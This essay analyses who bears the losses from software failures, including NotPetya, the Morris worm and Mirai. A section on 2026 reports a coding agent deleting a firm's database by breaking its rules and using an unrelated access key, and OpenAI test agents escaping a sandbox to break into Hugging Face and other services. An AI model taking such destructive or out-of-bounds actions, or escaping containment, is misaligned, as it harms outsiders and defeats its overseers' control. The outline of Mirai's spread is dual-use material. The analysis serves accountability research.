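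The victims' customers got through the disruption by spending cash and borrowing more. They did not noticeably cut jobs or investment, although American banks now considered them riskier and charged them higher interest rates. Within six months they had added more new suppliers than similar firms had, and in 2018 they were more likely to stop buying from the supplier that the attack had disrupted.

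Crosignani and colleagues found no significant effect on the eight companies' suppliers. But the suppliers' profits did fall slightly, and the margin of error is wide enough to allow a drop as large as the customers', so the finding doesn't show that suppliers were unharmed. If the measured fall is accurate, the suppliers lost about $0.9bn, calculated by the same method as the $7.3bn. Including this loss would lower the eight companies' share only to 18%.

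The customers' own customers also showed no drop, and this estimate is more precise. Their profits as a share of assets probably fell by less than 0.4 percentage points on average, if at all. But this group is very large, so even a fall too small to detect could add up to a large loss.

### Problems with the $7.3bn estimate

The $7.3bn estimate doesn't match the result it is based on. According to a footnote, Crosignani and colleagues combined the 1.3-point drop with the number of customers and their average assets and profit rates. Those figures imply that the customers earned about $558bn a year, and 1.3% of that is $7.3bn. But the drop Crosignani and colleagues measured was 1.3% of assets, not of profits. The customers had about $9.1tn of assets, so the loss would be $118bn a year.

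A loss of $118bn is hard to believe, since it is 65 times what the eight companies lost. The figure is probably so high because the study gave every customer equal weight, while the larger half held 96% of the assets. If the smaller half lost 2.6% of their assets and the larger half lost nothing, the average drop would still be 1.3 points, but the total would be only about $8.6bn a year. The $7.3bn may therefore be roughly right, but the footnote's calculation does not show that it is.

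Even if we accept the footnote's method, the customers' loss could be anywhere from about $0.7bn to $14bn. An alternative calculation of the margin of error, in the study's appendix, gives a wider range that just includes zero.

In an October 2020 draft, Crosignani and colleagues put the customers' loss at $10bn and the direct loss, for ten companies, at $2.2bn. They still reported a customers' loss four times the direct loss in the version that the *Journal of Financial Economics* published in 2023. Both versions used much the same data and the same conversion to dollars, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

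Gofman (2020), a finance researcher who discussed the draft at a conference, thought it might overstate the loss. The attack disrupted companies for weeks, but the study measured profits over two years, and other problems could have hurt the same customers in that time. He also wanted a closer match between the customers and the comparison firms. The later version partly addresses this by comparing customers only with firms of similar size and industry that also bought from the industries of the companies hit by the attack. The drop is then 1.2 points, almost the same as before.

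The eight companies' own losses are uncertain too. Merck's later total was $870m, according to Steinberg and colleagues, and some Maersk staff suspected their company's figure was too low. The reported costs also leave out most of the business the companies lost when customers left in 2018. The companies' share prices fell about 5% on average around the time they disclosed the damage, but several disclosed it alongside quarterly results that could also have moved the price.

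| Assumption | Eight companies' share |
|---|---|
| The study's figures | 20% |
| Merck lost $870m | 22% |
| The eight companies lost $5bn, including future business | 41% |
| Customers lost $0.7bn | 72% |
| Customers lost $14bn | 12% |
| Customers lost $118bn | 1.5% |

The $5bn figure is only an illustration. A share between 10% and 40% seems most likely, but the evidence does not rule out shares well outside that range.

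### Rivals' gains

Some of the customers' losses were transfers to competitors that won their sales, and the study did not measure the competitors' gains. Those gains could also have inflated the estimate of the customers' losses, because the competitors were often the comparison firms. Among the largest companies, the study had only about 2.7 comparison firms for each customer. If each customer lost $10 of profit and all of it went to those firms, each firm would gain about $3.70, and the gap between the two groups would be $13.70 instead of $10.

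Transfers matter more for the incentive ratio. If none of the $9.1bn combined loss was a transfer, the eight companies' ratio was 0.2. If half was, the net loss was about $4.6bn and the ratio was 0.4. The ratio would reach 1 only if 80% of the combined loss was a transfer. That is unlikely, because so much of the cost came from idle factories, delayed cargo and rebuilding computers.

### The attacker, the tax software and the missing victims

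Counting the eight companies as operators is only one way to divide the loss. It is somewhat unfair to them because they were victims of a foreign military's attack, even though they were also careless to varying degrees.

Intellect Service fits the definition of an operator at least as well, because it sent the infected updates to its customers' machines and could have prevented the infection by securing its servers. It seems to have paid nothing towards their losses, and a local software firm could not have covered $9.1bn. If it is the operator, its share of the loss is close to zero. The companies that used M.E.Doc are then the contract partners, and their own customers are outsiders who bore about 80% of the loss.

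The Russian officers who released the malware also bore almost none of the cost. A US grand jury indicted six of them in October 2020, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, but the indictment does not compensate the victims. The officers could probably have limited the damage. Crosignani and colleagues cite the earlier malware Stuxnet, which reportedly infected more than 100,000 computers but damaged only its target, Iranian equipment for enriching uranium.

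The study also leaves out many of the worst-hit victims. Gofman quotes a senior Ukrainian official's estimate that the attack wiped a tenth of the country's computers. A White House assessment put the total damage at $10bn. If that total covers only direct damage, the eight companies' $1.8bn was less than a fifth of it.

Hospitals are missing because they are not listed companies. Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, lost its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ charges Russian GRU hackers for global malware campaigns*. A judge dismissed its lawsuit against Nuance, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Judge throws out Heritage Valley Health System's lawsuit against Nuance*. In *Princeton Community Hospital v. Nuance* (2020), a different court let another hospital's claim go ahead. That hospital alleged that the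 malware infected Nuance's system first and then destroyed the data on the hospital's network.

The losses of truckers who served Maersk's ports are mostly missing too. The head of an American trucking association estimated their unreimbursed costs in the tens of millions of dollars. Some insurers refused to pay for the damage, arguing that NotPetya was an act of war, but the shares above are calculated before insurance, so these refusals don't affect them.

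### Would an accident multiply losses in the same way?

Customers lose money when a supplier stops delivering and they can't buy elsewhere, whether or not the stoppage was deliberate. A faulty update that halted Maersk for as long as NotPetya did would have cost its customers about as much.

A multiple of four is probably too high for most accidents, because they end sooner than NotPetya did. NotPetya destroyed data, and many of the companies it hit stopped operating for three to four weeks. A faulty update usually leaves the data intact, and most companies recovered from the CrowdStrike outage within days. Customers can often cover a gap of a few days from stock or catch up afterwards.

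But an accident could leave customers with fewer alternatives. NotPetya mainly struck companies with offices in Ukraine, so if one of a customer's five suppliers was hit, the customer could usually turn to the other four. If all five run the same software, one bad update can stop them together. Banks were unharmed in 2017 and kept lending to the affected customers, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021). A failure that disabled banks as well could force customers to cut jobs and investment.

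The multiple does not apply to trading failures like Knight's, where most of the loss is another trader's gain and no customer is waiting for a delivery. When an accident stops a supplier of goods or services, the multiple is probably close to zero if the stoppage lasts a day and customers have plenty of alternatives, but it could reach four or more if the stoppage lasts weeks and they have none.

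## The Morris worm and botnets, where the operator barely notices the harm

The companies that NotPetya disabled lost about $1.8bn, too much to overlook, but a program can also harm others while costing the person running it almost nothing. The Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet in 1988, and its author paid a $10,050 fine. Since 2016, attackers have used millions of cameras, routers and video recorders to knock websites offline, mostly without the owners finding out.

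### How the Morris worm outran its author

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, wrote one to show how weak the internet's security was. According to the Second Circuit's 1991 ruling on his appeal, *United States v. Morris*, he wanted it to spread widely but use so little computing time that nobody would notice. He released it on 2 November 1988 from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to hide where it came from.

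The worm checked whether a computer already had a copy, and usually moved on if it did. Morris feared that programmers would stop the worm by making their computers falsely report a copy, so he had it install another copy every seventh time anyway. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check the same computer. Copies piled up until many machines crashed or froze. Morris and a friend sent anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that the instructions arrived too late.

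Morris was the operator. He intended the worm to spread to computers but not to crash them, so the crashes were a software control failure. Nearly all the universities, military sites and laboratories it reached were third parties.

The audit office of the US Congress reported that there was no official count of the Morris worm's damage (GAO, 1989). It cited a Harvard researcher's estimate of $100,000 to $10m, mostly for staff time and lost computing time. The bottom of that range is almost certainly too low, since two government laboratories put their losses at $172,500. The usual figure of 6,000 infected computers is reportedly based on the assumption that the whole internet had MIT's infection rate of 10%. The Harvard researcher thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more likely.

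Besides the fine, the court gave Morris three years of probation and 400 hours of community service. His sentence included no compensation for the victims, so his share of the loss was close to zero. Counting only the fine, his incentive ratio was between 0.001 and 0.06. The Associated Press (1990) reported that prosecutors had asked for five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. Even that fine would have been only 2.5% of the highest damage estimate.

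A graduate student probably fears prison more than a fine. But the threat of prison deters only people who expect to cause damage, and Morris thought his worm would go unnoticed.

### How Mirai turned cameras into weapons

A botnet is a group of computers or other devices that an attacker has infected and controls remotely. Attackers often use botnets for distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which thousands of devices send a website so much traffic that real visitors can't get through.

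Mirai, which appeared in August 2016, mainly infected cameras, routers and video recorders. According to *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, an infected device tried random internet addresses until it found another device that accepted remote logins. It then tried ten username and password pairs from a list of 62, many of them factory settings. If a pair worked, the infected device sent the details to a server, and a separate program installed Mirai on the new device. Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and about 600,000 at its peak.

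The attackers meant to do harm, but the owners and makers of the devices did not. For them, each attack was a software control failure, much like NotPetya's spread through companies outside Ukraine.

In September 2016 someone paid Mirai's creators a few hundred dollars to attack KrebsOnSecurity, a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs. Krebs had recently exposed two men who allegedly ran an attack-for-hire service. The attack lasted 77 hours. It used 24,000 devices and peaked at 620 gigabits per second, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2018).

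The security company Akamai had been protecting the site for free. It dropped Krebs with about two hours' notice because the attack, nearly twice as large as any it had seen, was causing problems for its paying customers. The site returned days later under a free Google service for journalists. Akamai executives said the attack would probably have cost the company millions of dollars if it had continued, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2016). Another firm quoted Krebs $150,000 to $200,000 a year for the same kind of protection. That price is much lower than Akamai's estimate, probably because a protection firm spreads the cost of rare, huge attacks over many customers.

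The figure of 24,000 devices comes from one of Mirai's authors and may be too low. To reach 620 gigabits per second, 24,000 devices would each have had to send about 26 megabits per second, more than many home connections could upload in 2016. Antonakakis and colleagues report that a one-minute attack on the site on 25 September came from 158,800 internet addresses.

### What the attack cost the devices' owners

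Four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated what the attack cost the people whose devices took part. They bought several devices to infect with Mirai in a lab, but only two still allowed them to install it, according to The Register's *Mirai botnet cost you $13.50 per infected thing, say boffins*. They then measured the extra electricity and bandwidth the infected devices used. Infection raised a video recorder's electricity use by less than 1% and a Samsung camera's by about 13%. In half an hour the recorder used 3 MB of bandwidth and the camera just over 6 MB.

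The researchers applied their cost model to 24,000 devices for 77 hours and estimated a total cost of $323,973.75, or $13.50 per device. Nearly all of this was for bandwidth, which cost $4,207.03 an hour, compared with $0.42 for electricity, according to Osborne, in *Mirai DDoS attack against KrebsOnSecurity cost device owners $300,000*. These hourly figures must cover all the devices together, because they add up to the study's total over 77 hours. Electricity for the whole attack cost about $32, or roughly a tenth of a cent per device.

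Even $13.50 is probably more than most owners lost. Most people with fast home internet have no tight limit on data, so the extra traffic would have added nothing to their bills. The researchers acknowledged this but told KrebsOnSecurity that providers still have to carry the traffic and will probably raise their prices to pay for it. If so, all of a provider's customers pay, including those with no infected device, and the owner of a hijacked camera can't connect a higher bill with the camera.

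The lab readings don't establish the bandwidth cost either. At 6 MB per half hour, the camera would have used only about 1 GB during the whole attack. The $13.50 therefore depends mostly on assumptions about how much traffic an attacking device sends and what providers charge for it. If only one owner in ten paid extra, at $13.50 each, the owners' total loss was about $32,400.

Small losses like these could still matter in court. KrebsOnSecurity reports that many investigations fail because the known damage is below the $50,000 to $100,000 that often justifies a federal prosecution. The Berkeley total would pass that threshold even without evidence from the website the attackers targeted.

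### Owner, manufacturer, provider or attacker?

The device owners fit the definition of an operator fairly well. They ran the devices, and many could have prevented the infection by changing a password, although some devices had passwords that nobody could change.

The owners' share of the loss depends on what the attack cost Krebs and the companies protecting his site. The low case below uses $200,000, the higher price Krebs was quoted for a year's protection. The middle case uses $2m, the lowest figure consistent with Akamai's "millions", and the high case uses $5m, which is a guess.

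| Victims' cost | Owners' share if they lost $324,000 | Owners' share if they lost $32,400 |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 62% | 14% |
| $2m | 14% | 1.6% |
| $5m | 6% | 0.6% |

These losses were probably not transfers, so the owners' incentive ratio is about the same as their share. But both numbers are too high as measures of how much reason the owners had to act, because the 62% share consists of 24,000 losses of $13.50 each, which hardly anyone noticed.

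In the $2m case, each device did about $83 of damage to the victims, close to the price of a new one, since most sold for less than $100. But an owner who secured a camera would have prevented much less than $83 of harm, because the attackers had hundreds of thousands of other devices to use instead.

The manufacturers could have prevented far more. Antonakakis and colleagues found that the market shares and design decisions of a few companies strongly influenced which devices Mirai infected. Giving each device its own random password would have defeated Mirai's list of 62 guesses. If the manufacturers count as the operators, then the operators bore none of the measured loss. In the $2m case, using the Berkeley total, the device owners, who were the manufacturers' contract partners, bore 14% of the loss, and Krebs and the companies protecting his site bore the other 86% as outsiders.

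American law gave the manufacturers little reason to worry about either group. Crootof (2019) argues that contract and tort law together shield makers of connected devices from liability, partly through contract terms that limit what customers can claim.

Internet providers are harder to count as operators because they carry the traffic but don't run most of the devices, though some supply their customers' routers. If they absorbed the cost of the bandwidth, they bore the 14% and the device owners bore only the $32 of electricity. Providers could protect strangers by disconnecting infected customers, but this would annoy the people who pay them. Many had not adopted a standard more than ten years old for blocking traffic with forged return addresses, which attackers use in some other attacks.

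The person who ordered the attack got what they paid for, so it was not a failure for them. If they paid $500, that was about 0.02% of the total loss in the $2m case, and the money went to Mirai's authors, not to the victims.

### Aisuru and the takedown of March 2026

Mirai's creators published its code soon after the attack on Krebs, and other people have built botnets from it since. One of these, Aisuru, emerged in late 2024 and was launching record-breaking attacks by mid-2025. A variant of Aisuru called Kimwolf appeared in October 2025 and could infect devices that a home router would normally hide from the internet, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026).

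On 19 March 2026 American, Canadian and German authorities took down servers that controlled Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets. Together the four had infected more than 3 million devices, including hundreds of thousands in the US (Tsvetkova, 2026, *US says it disrupted botnets that infected over 3 million devices worldwide*). Some attacks had reached about 30 terabits per second (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026, *US-led raid disrupts record DDoS botnets worldwide*). That is 48 times the peak of the 2016 attack on Krebs.

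Some victims reported tens of thousands of dollars in losses and repair costs, but the authorities gave no total. CyberScoop's *Justice Department disrupts botnet networks that hijacked 3 million devices* puts the number of attacks at more than 300,000. This seems to be a count of commands, and attackers often send several for one attack. Antonakakis and colleagues grouped 64,000 Mirai commands into 15,194 attacks. At the same rate, the roughly 316,000 commands from the four newer botnets would amount to about 75,000 attacks.

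If one in ten of those attacks cost its victim $30,000, the total was about $225m, or $75 for each infected device. The one-in-ten share is a guess, and the true total could easily be ten times smaller or several times larger.

The takedown worked only briefly. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*, a study by a company that scans the internet for exposed devices, found that only 9% of Aisuru's reported control servers stayed active afterwards. But within four months the number of reported servers was more than double the number before the takedown. Volunteers submit these reports, so some of the increase may reflect closer attention.

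Kimwolf split into more than 20 competing botnets, according to figures from the network equipment maker Nokia that Censys cites. The record-breaking attacks became less frequent, but the number of devices available for attacks each day rose from about 1 million to between 8 and 9 million. Nokia took part in the takedown and sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in showing that the threat remains large.

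### Whether anyone has more reason to act than in 2016

Within three weeks of the attack on Krebs, the security expert Bruce Schneier predicted that the market would not fix the problem. He argued in *Security Economics of the Internet of Things*, published on Schneier on Security, that the owners didn't care because their devices were cheap and still worked, and the sellers didn't care because they had moved on to newer models. The harm fell on other people, so he wanted governments to regulate the manufacturers or make them liable.

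His description of the owners still holds. Most can't tell when a device is infected, and many couldn't repair it if they knew, because only the manufacturer can replace its built-in software. Boa's developers abandoned the web server program in 2005, but more than 500,000 machines on the internet still appeared to run it in July 2026, according to Censys.

Manufacturers face somewhat more pressure, since some governments have passed laws on default passwords and product security. But Boa often comes in software that the chip maker supplies. The company that sells the camera may not know Boa is there, and the chip maker has little reason to remove it.

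People who run botnets risk arrest. All three of Mirai's creators pleaded guilty, and in May 2026 the FBI announced the arrest of a Canadian man accused of running Kimwolf. But arrests do little to compensate victims. KrebsOnSecurity's sources identified the main suspects behind Kimwolf as a 22-year-old and a 15-year-old, who are unlikely to have anything close to $225m.

Internet providers' incentives have probably changed the most, because finding and isolating infected devices now protects their own business as well as strangers' websites. If a provider's customers own a thirtieth of the devices in a 30-terabit-per-second attack, about 1 terabit per second leaves its network, which is more than the whole attack on Krebs. That much traffic could slow service for customers who have no infected devices. Malware can also disable customers' equipment, as in November 2016, when an attack using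 Mirai cut off more than 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers.

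## AI agents that harmed their users and outsiders in 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI found out only after Hugging Face reported the attack. Similarly, most owners of the cameras in the Mirai botnet never learned that their devices had attacked anyone. In April 2026, an AI agent used by PocketOS, a small software firm, deleted the firm's database. PocketOS noticed within minutes because the database was its own. Nobody seems to have published a dollar figure for the losses from either 2026 failure, so the operator's share is even less certain than in the earlier cases.

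### How an AI agent deleted PocketOS's database

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies and similar businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, gives a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On 24 April the firm was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine job in a test copy of its systems. The agent ran into a login problem and, without asking, tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. The deletion took nine seconds and erased both the live database and the volume's backups, which Railway stored on the same volume.

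The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. It deleted the volume using an access key from a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that key to manage web addresses and did not know it could also delete data. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed and broken its rules. This is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can write a plausible explanation for an action regardless of what caused it.

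PocketOS is the operator, since it ran the agent and could have prevented most of the damage by keeping a recent backup somewhere else. Crane mostly blames Cursor and Railway. His criticism of Railway is fair, because its system deleted live data without asking for confirmation. But he had contacted lawyers by the time he wrote, so he had a reason to play down his own firm's part. If Railway or Cursor counts as the operator instead, PocketOS becomes a contract partner and its customers become outsiders.

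### What PocketOS's customers lost

The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old, so every booking and new customer since then was missing. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. He expected the mismatched billing records to take weeks to sort out.

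Leib (2026), citing both Crane and Railway, reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the lost data had been recovered by 30 April. The recovery probably spared the rental companies most of their potential losses, but they had already done much of the emergency work.

Crane doesn't estimate these losses in dollars. His only dollar figure is for a different incident, in which a Cursor agent deleted a website's content system at a reported cost of $57,000. Suppose PocketOS lost $25,000 in staff time and cancelled subscriptions, and each customer lost $500 in staff time and missed rentals. PocketOS would have borne 50% of the total loss if it had 50 customers and 20% if it had 200. These numbers are invented, but they show how a small software firm can easily bear less than half the cost of its own mistake. Even if each customer loses little,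 the firm's share falls as the number of customers grows.

PocketOS still had good reason to be careful. Its customers knew who had lost their bookings, and they could cancel. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) points out that cyber policies are usually written for losses caused by an intruder, so PocketOS might also have had to pay for its own losses without insurance. An independent daily backup would have cost little by comparison. Like Knight and CrowdStrike, PocketOS seems to have overlooked the danger.

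### The break-ins at Hugging Face and an Australian Medicare portal

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models, including an unreleased one, could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off some of their usual safeguards, and the test was supposed to run without internet access. The agents reached the internet anyway and attacked Hugging Face. California alleges that about 700 of them took part over roughly two and a half days and took some 17,600 actions, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

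Hugging Face detected the intrusion, reported it to the FBI and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models had carried out the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

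Both break-ins fit the definition of a software control failure. OpenAI, the operator in both cases, wanted its agents to attack only targets inside a test, but they attacked real organisations and it did not stop them in time. Hugging Face, its users, the Australian government and Medicare patients are outsiders because they had no agreement with OpenAI about these tests, whatever other dealings they had with it.

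OpenAI missed warnings, as Knight's staff did when they ignored 97 emails. On 13 May, OpenAI's agents hijacked two Hugging Face users' accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. A German researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, discovered this four months later and told Reuters that catching it in May could have prevented the July attack, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026). Neither he nor OpenAI found evidence that the May activity was part of that attack, but if OpenAI had noticed it, the company would have known that its agents were getting out. OpenAI has acknowledged that it should have acted sooner on some early signals.

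OpenAI already had the precaution that was missing. According to its technical report on the incident, the guardrails on its released products would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe.

### What the break-ins cost outsiders

To work out what the agents had done, Hugging Face first tried commercial AI tools, but they would not process the attack code because they could not distinguish an investigation from an attack. It then ran GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers to review more than 17,000 actions, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. If 30 employees spent six weeks on the investigation and repairs at $5,000 a week each, the work cost $900,000. The true figure could be several times higher or lower.

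The agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials, the passwords or keys that Hugging Face's services use. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that users download. The company was then still checking whether customers' data was affected. A fuller account on 27 July added findings about customers' content, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

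No user seems to have reported losing money. OpenAI had no plans to sell what its agents copied, so the exposure probably did much less harm than if a criminal had stolen the same data. Some users will still have spent time changing passwords and checking their files.

The agents also used four accounts on four other public services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the technology company Modal Labs had also detected access by OpenAI's agent. Outside researchers later linked OpenAI's agents to activity on a dormant German wiki and on RubyGems, a library of code that programmers share. OpenAI's staff realised that its AI was responsible for the RubyGems activity only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, had found it. There are probably other victims who don't know what happened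 to them.

Some of the cost fell on companies that the agents never attacked. The agents found unknown flaws in a product made by the software firm JFrog. JFrog had to write fixes, and customers who run the product on their own servers had to install them, according to SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach*. If 5,000 customers each spent four hours on this at $100 an hour, the total was $2m, more than twice the guess for Hugging Face. But the flaws already existed, and a criminal could have found them first, so at least part of that $2m was worth spending and isn't a loss.

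Even less is known about the costs of the Medicare breach. Australia's prime minister described its direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age. The government had to investigate, and by November it was planning tougher rules for AI. If the agent had exposed patients' records, the three-month delay could have made the harm worse, because patients could not guard against a leak they hadn't heard about.

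### Hugging Face's request for $100m of computing power

Delangue asked OpenAI to publish complete records of what its agents had done and to commit $100m of computing power, so that Hugging Face users could build defences against such attacks. He did not sue or ask for damages. OpenAI had not agreed to either request by 27 July, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*.

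OpenAI published its technical report in August and commissioned a separate independent one. These steps partly met his first request, though reports are not complete records. The companies do not seem to have announced any deal on the computing power. On 3 September the chip maker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93bn, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

The $100m is a poor measure of what Hugging Face lost. No victim has publicly reported a loss close to that size, and most of the computing power would have gone to outside developers. If OpenAI had provided it, the cost would have counted in OpenAI's incentive ratio, but only the part that reached the victims would have counted as compensation in its share.

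The sale is weak evidence that the attack did no lasting damage to Hugging Face. Nvidia was willing to pay almost $13bn seven weeks after the disclosure. But it might have paid more without the attack, and a price 1% lower would have cost Hugging Face's owners about $130m, far more than any plausible bill for the investigation.

### What OpenAI spent on itself

OpenAI (2026) hired outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, to check what its models had done. It also worked with METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, on an outside assessment of the models' behaviour. In its technical report, OpenAI promised tighter network controls, regular security tests, closer monitoring of its agents and a central team for handling incidents. The agents had also gained administrator-level access to some of OpenAI's own systems, which the company presumably had to inspect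 and repair.

Lost time may have been the largest cost. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI would pause some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). If idle computers and staff time cost $10m a day, this second pause would have cost $110m over 11 days. The daily figure is invented, and OpenAI could have reduced the cost by using the computers for something else.

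Whether this money belongs in the estimate is debatable. OpenAI began the September pause after a research model gained limited internet access, so the pause was a response to that further failure as well as to the July attack. As for the new safeguards, if OpenAI should have been monitoring its tests all along, the monitoring it pays for now is an ordinary cost of running such tests safely. Counting it as a loss from the attack would make OpenAI's losses look larger the less it had spent on safety beforehand.

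### California's lawsuit

Governments responded faster than the victims' lawyers. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and stop this kind of testing until it could show the tests were under control. In September a public-interest law group sued OpenAI in California over the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the state's own suit on 16 November.

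Bonta claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, partly by misleading the public about how closely it watched its experiments. He also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning an activity that harms or endangers a whole community. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* essentially makes the economic argument about externalities, that the public should not have to pay for protection against AI companies' risky tests.

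California says in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 of these incidents, according to *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (Rijo, 2026). Rijo also notes that the state's press release calls the Hugging Face attack one of at least 80 "cyber incidents", but the complaint describes only some of the 80 as attacks on outsiders. The number of victims could therefore be much smaller than 80. The state accuses OpenAI of withholding details that would settle the question.

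OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to its published reports, new safeguards and notices to the affected organisations (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If other labs do have the same problem, this may help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than they were, but it would not reduce what Hugging Face had to spend. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

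California wants the court to make OpenAI change its testing, end the alleged nuisance, and give up any profits from the practices, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). It also wants civil penalties, and restitution for people who lost money.

Restitution may do little for the victims, because under the Unfair Competition Law courts can generally order defendants to return only money or property they obtained through the unlawful practice. That would probably exclude the wages Hugging Face paid its investigators, since the money never went to OpenAI. A customer who bought a subscription because of misleading safety promises would have a better claim, even though the agents never touched that customer's data.

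The penalties are $2,500 per violation for each of the suit's two defendants, OpenAI's non-profit foundation and its main company. What they would pay depends on what the court counts as a violation. The total would be $400,000 if it counts each of 80 losses of control, or $88m if it counts each of the 17,600 moves against Hugging Face. It could be far higher if the court counts each misleading statement to each user, since ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users.

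### How far OpenAI's share can be estimated

OpenAI has not announced any compensation to Hugging Face or the other victims, who appear to have paid for their own investigations and repairs. OpenAI has probably spent more than Hugging Face, because it had to investigate the same attack, check its own systems and answer several governments.

The table includes a guess of $10m for what OpenAI spent on investigations, reports and lawyers. The second column adds $110m for the September pause, which is also a guess.

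| Outsiders' total loss | OpenAI's share without the pause | OpenAI's share with the pause |
|---|---|---|
| $5m | 67% | 96% |
| $50m | 17% | 71% |

The range is too wide to say, even roughly, whether OpenAI bore most of the loss. Its legal costs alone could change the answer. If OpenAI's costs reached $196m, as CrowdStrike's direct costs did, its share would be about 80%, even if outsiders had lost $50m and the pause were excluded.

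Penalties would raise OpenAI's incentive ratio but not its share. Most of the outsiders' costs were staff time and repairs, so few were transfers. If outsiders lost $50m and OpenAI spent $10m, the net loss was $60m and OpenAI's incentive ratio was about 0.17. Raising the ratio to 1 would take a $50m penalty. At $2,500 per violation, the court would have to find 10,000 violations by each of the two defendants.

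These figures cover only the known incidents. OpenAI had disclosed 27 of at least 80 incidents. If it paid only for those 27, it would have to pay about three times the harm they did to face the full cost on average. This follows Shavell's rule for injurers who sometimes escape liability, and it assumes that the undisclosed incidents did as much harm as the disclosed ones. They may well have done less, since some seem to have stayed inside OpenAI's own systems.

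The figures also leave out harm that could have happened but didn't. Developers download models from Hugging Face and run them in their own products, so agents that altered a popular model could have harmed thousands of companies. Suppose one such break-in in a hundred cost outsiders $10bn and the rest cost them $5m each. The average would be about $105m, far more than the cost of 99 of the hundred. OpenAI's own costs from one of the $5m break-ins, even including the pause, would then be a poor guide to whether it had enough reason to prevent the $10bn one.

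## The cases compared

OpenAI's share of the losses from the Hugging Face break-ins could be from 17% to 96%, because nearly every figure behind it is a guess. Some of the older cases have better figures. Knight Capital bore at least two-thirds of the losses from its failure, while CrowdStrike has so far borne about 3% to 6% of the losses from its own.

The table shows each group's loss after any repayments, in dollars at the exchange rates of the time. A blank cell means that nobody has measured the loss or anything from which to calculate it.

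| Case | Operator | Operator bore | Contract partners bore | Outsiders bore | Repaid | Operator's share | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, 2012 | Knight | $612m | | $100m | $0 | 67–94% | Good for Knight, one draft study for outsiders |
| J-Com, 2005 | Mizuho | $258m | $92m | | $92m, by the exchange | 74% | Good: company reports and a court judgment |
| HanMag, 2013 | HanMag | $6m–$20m | $39m | | $3m | 13–33% | Fair: court rulings and press reports |
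| NotPetya, 2017 | Eight companies | $1.8bn | $7.3bn | | | 10–40% | Fair for the companies, one uncertain study for customers |
| Mirai attack on Krebs, 2016 | Device owners | $0.03m–$0.3m | | $0.2m–$5m | $0 | 0.6–62% | Poor: a lab test and price quotes |
| Flash crash, 2010 | Mutual fund | $41m–$123m | | $100m–$980m | $0 | 4–55% | Poor: good trading records, but assumed prices |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | CrowdStrike | $360m | $5.3bn | | $100m | 3–6% | Good for CrowdStrike, a commercial model for customers |
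| Morris worm, 1988 | Morris | $0 | | $0.1m–$10m | $0 | about 0% | Poor: one researcher's rough range |
| Citigroup, 2022 | Citigroup | $48m | | | $0 | | Good for Citigroup only |
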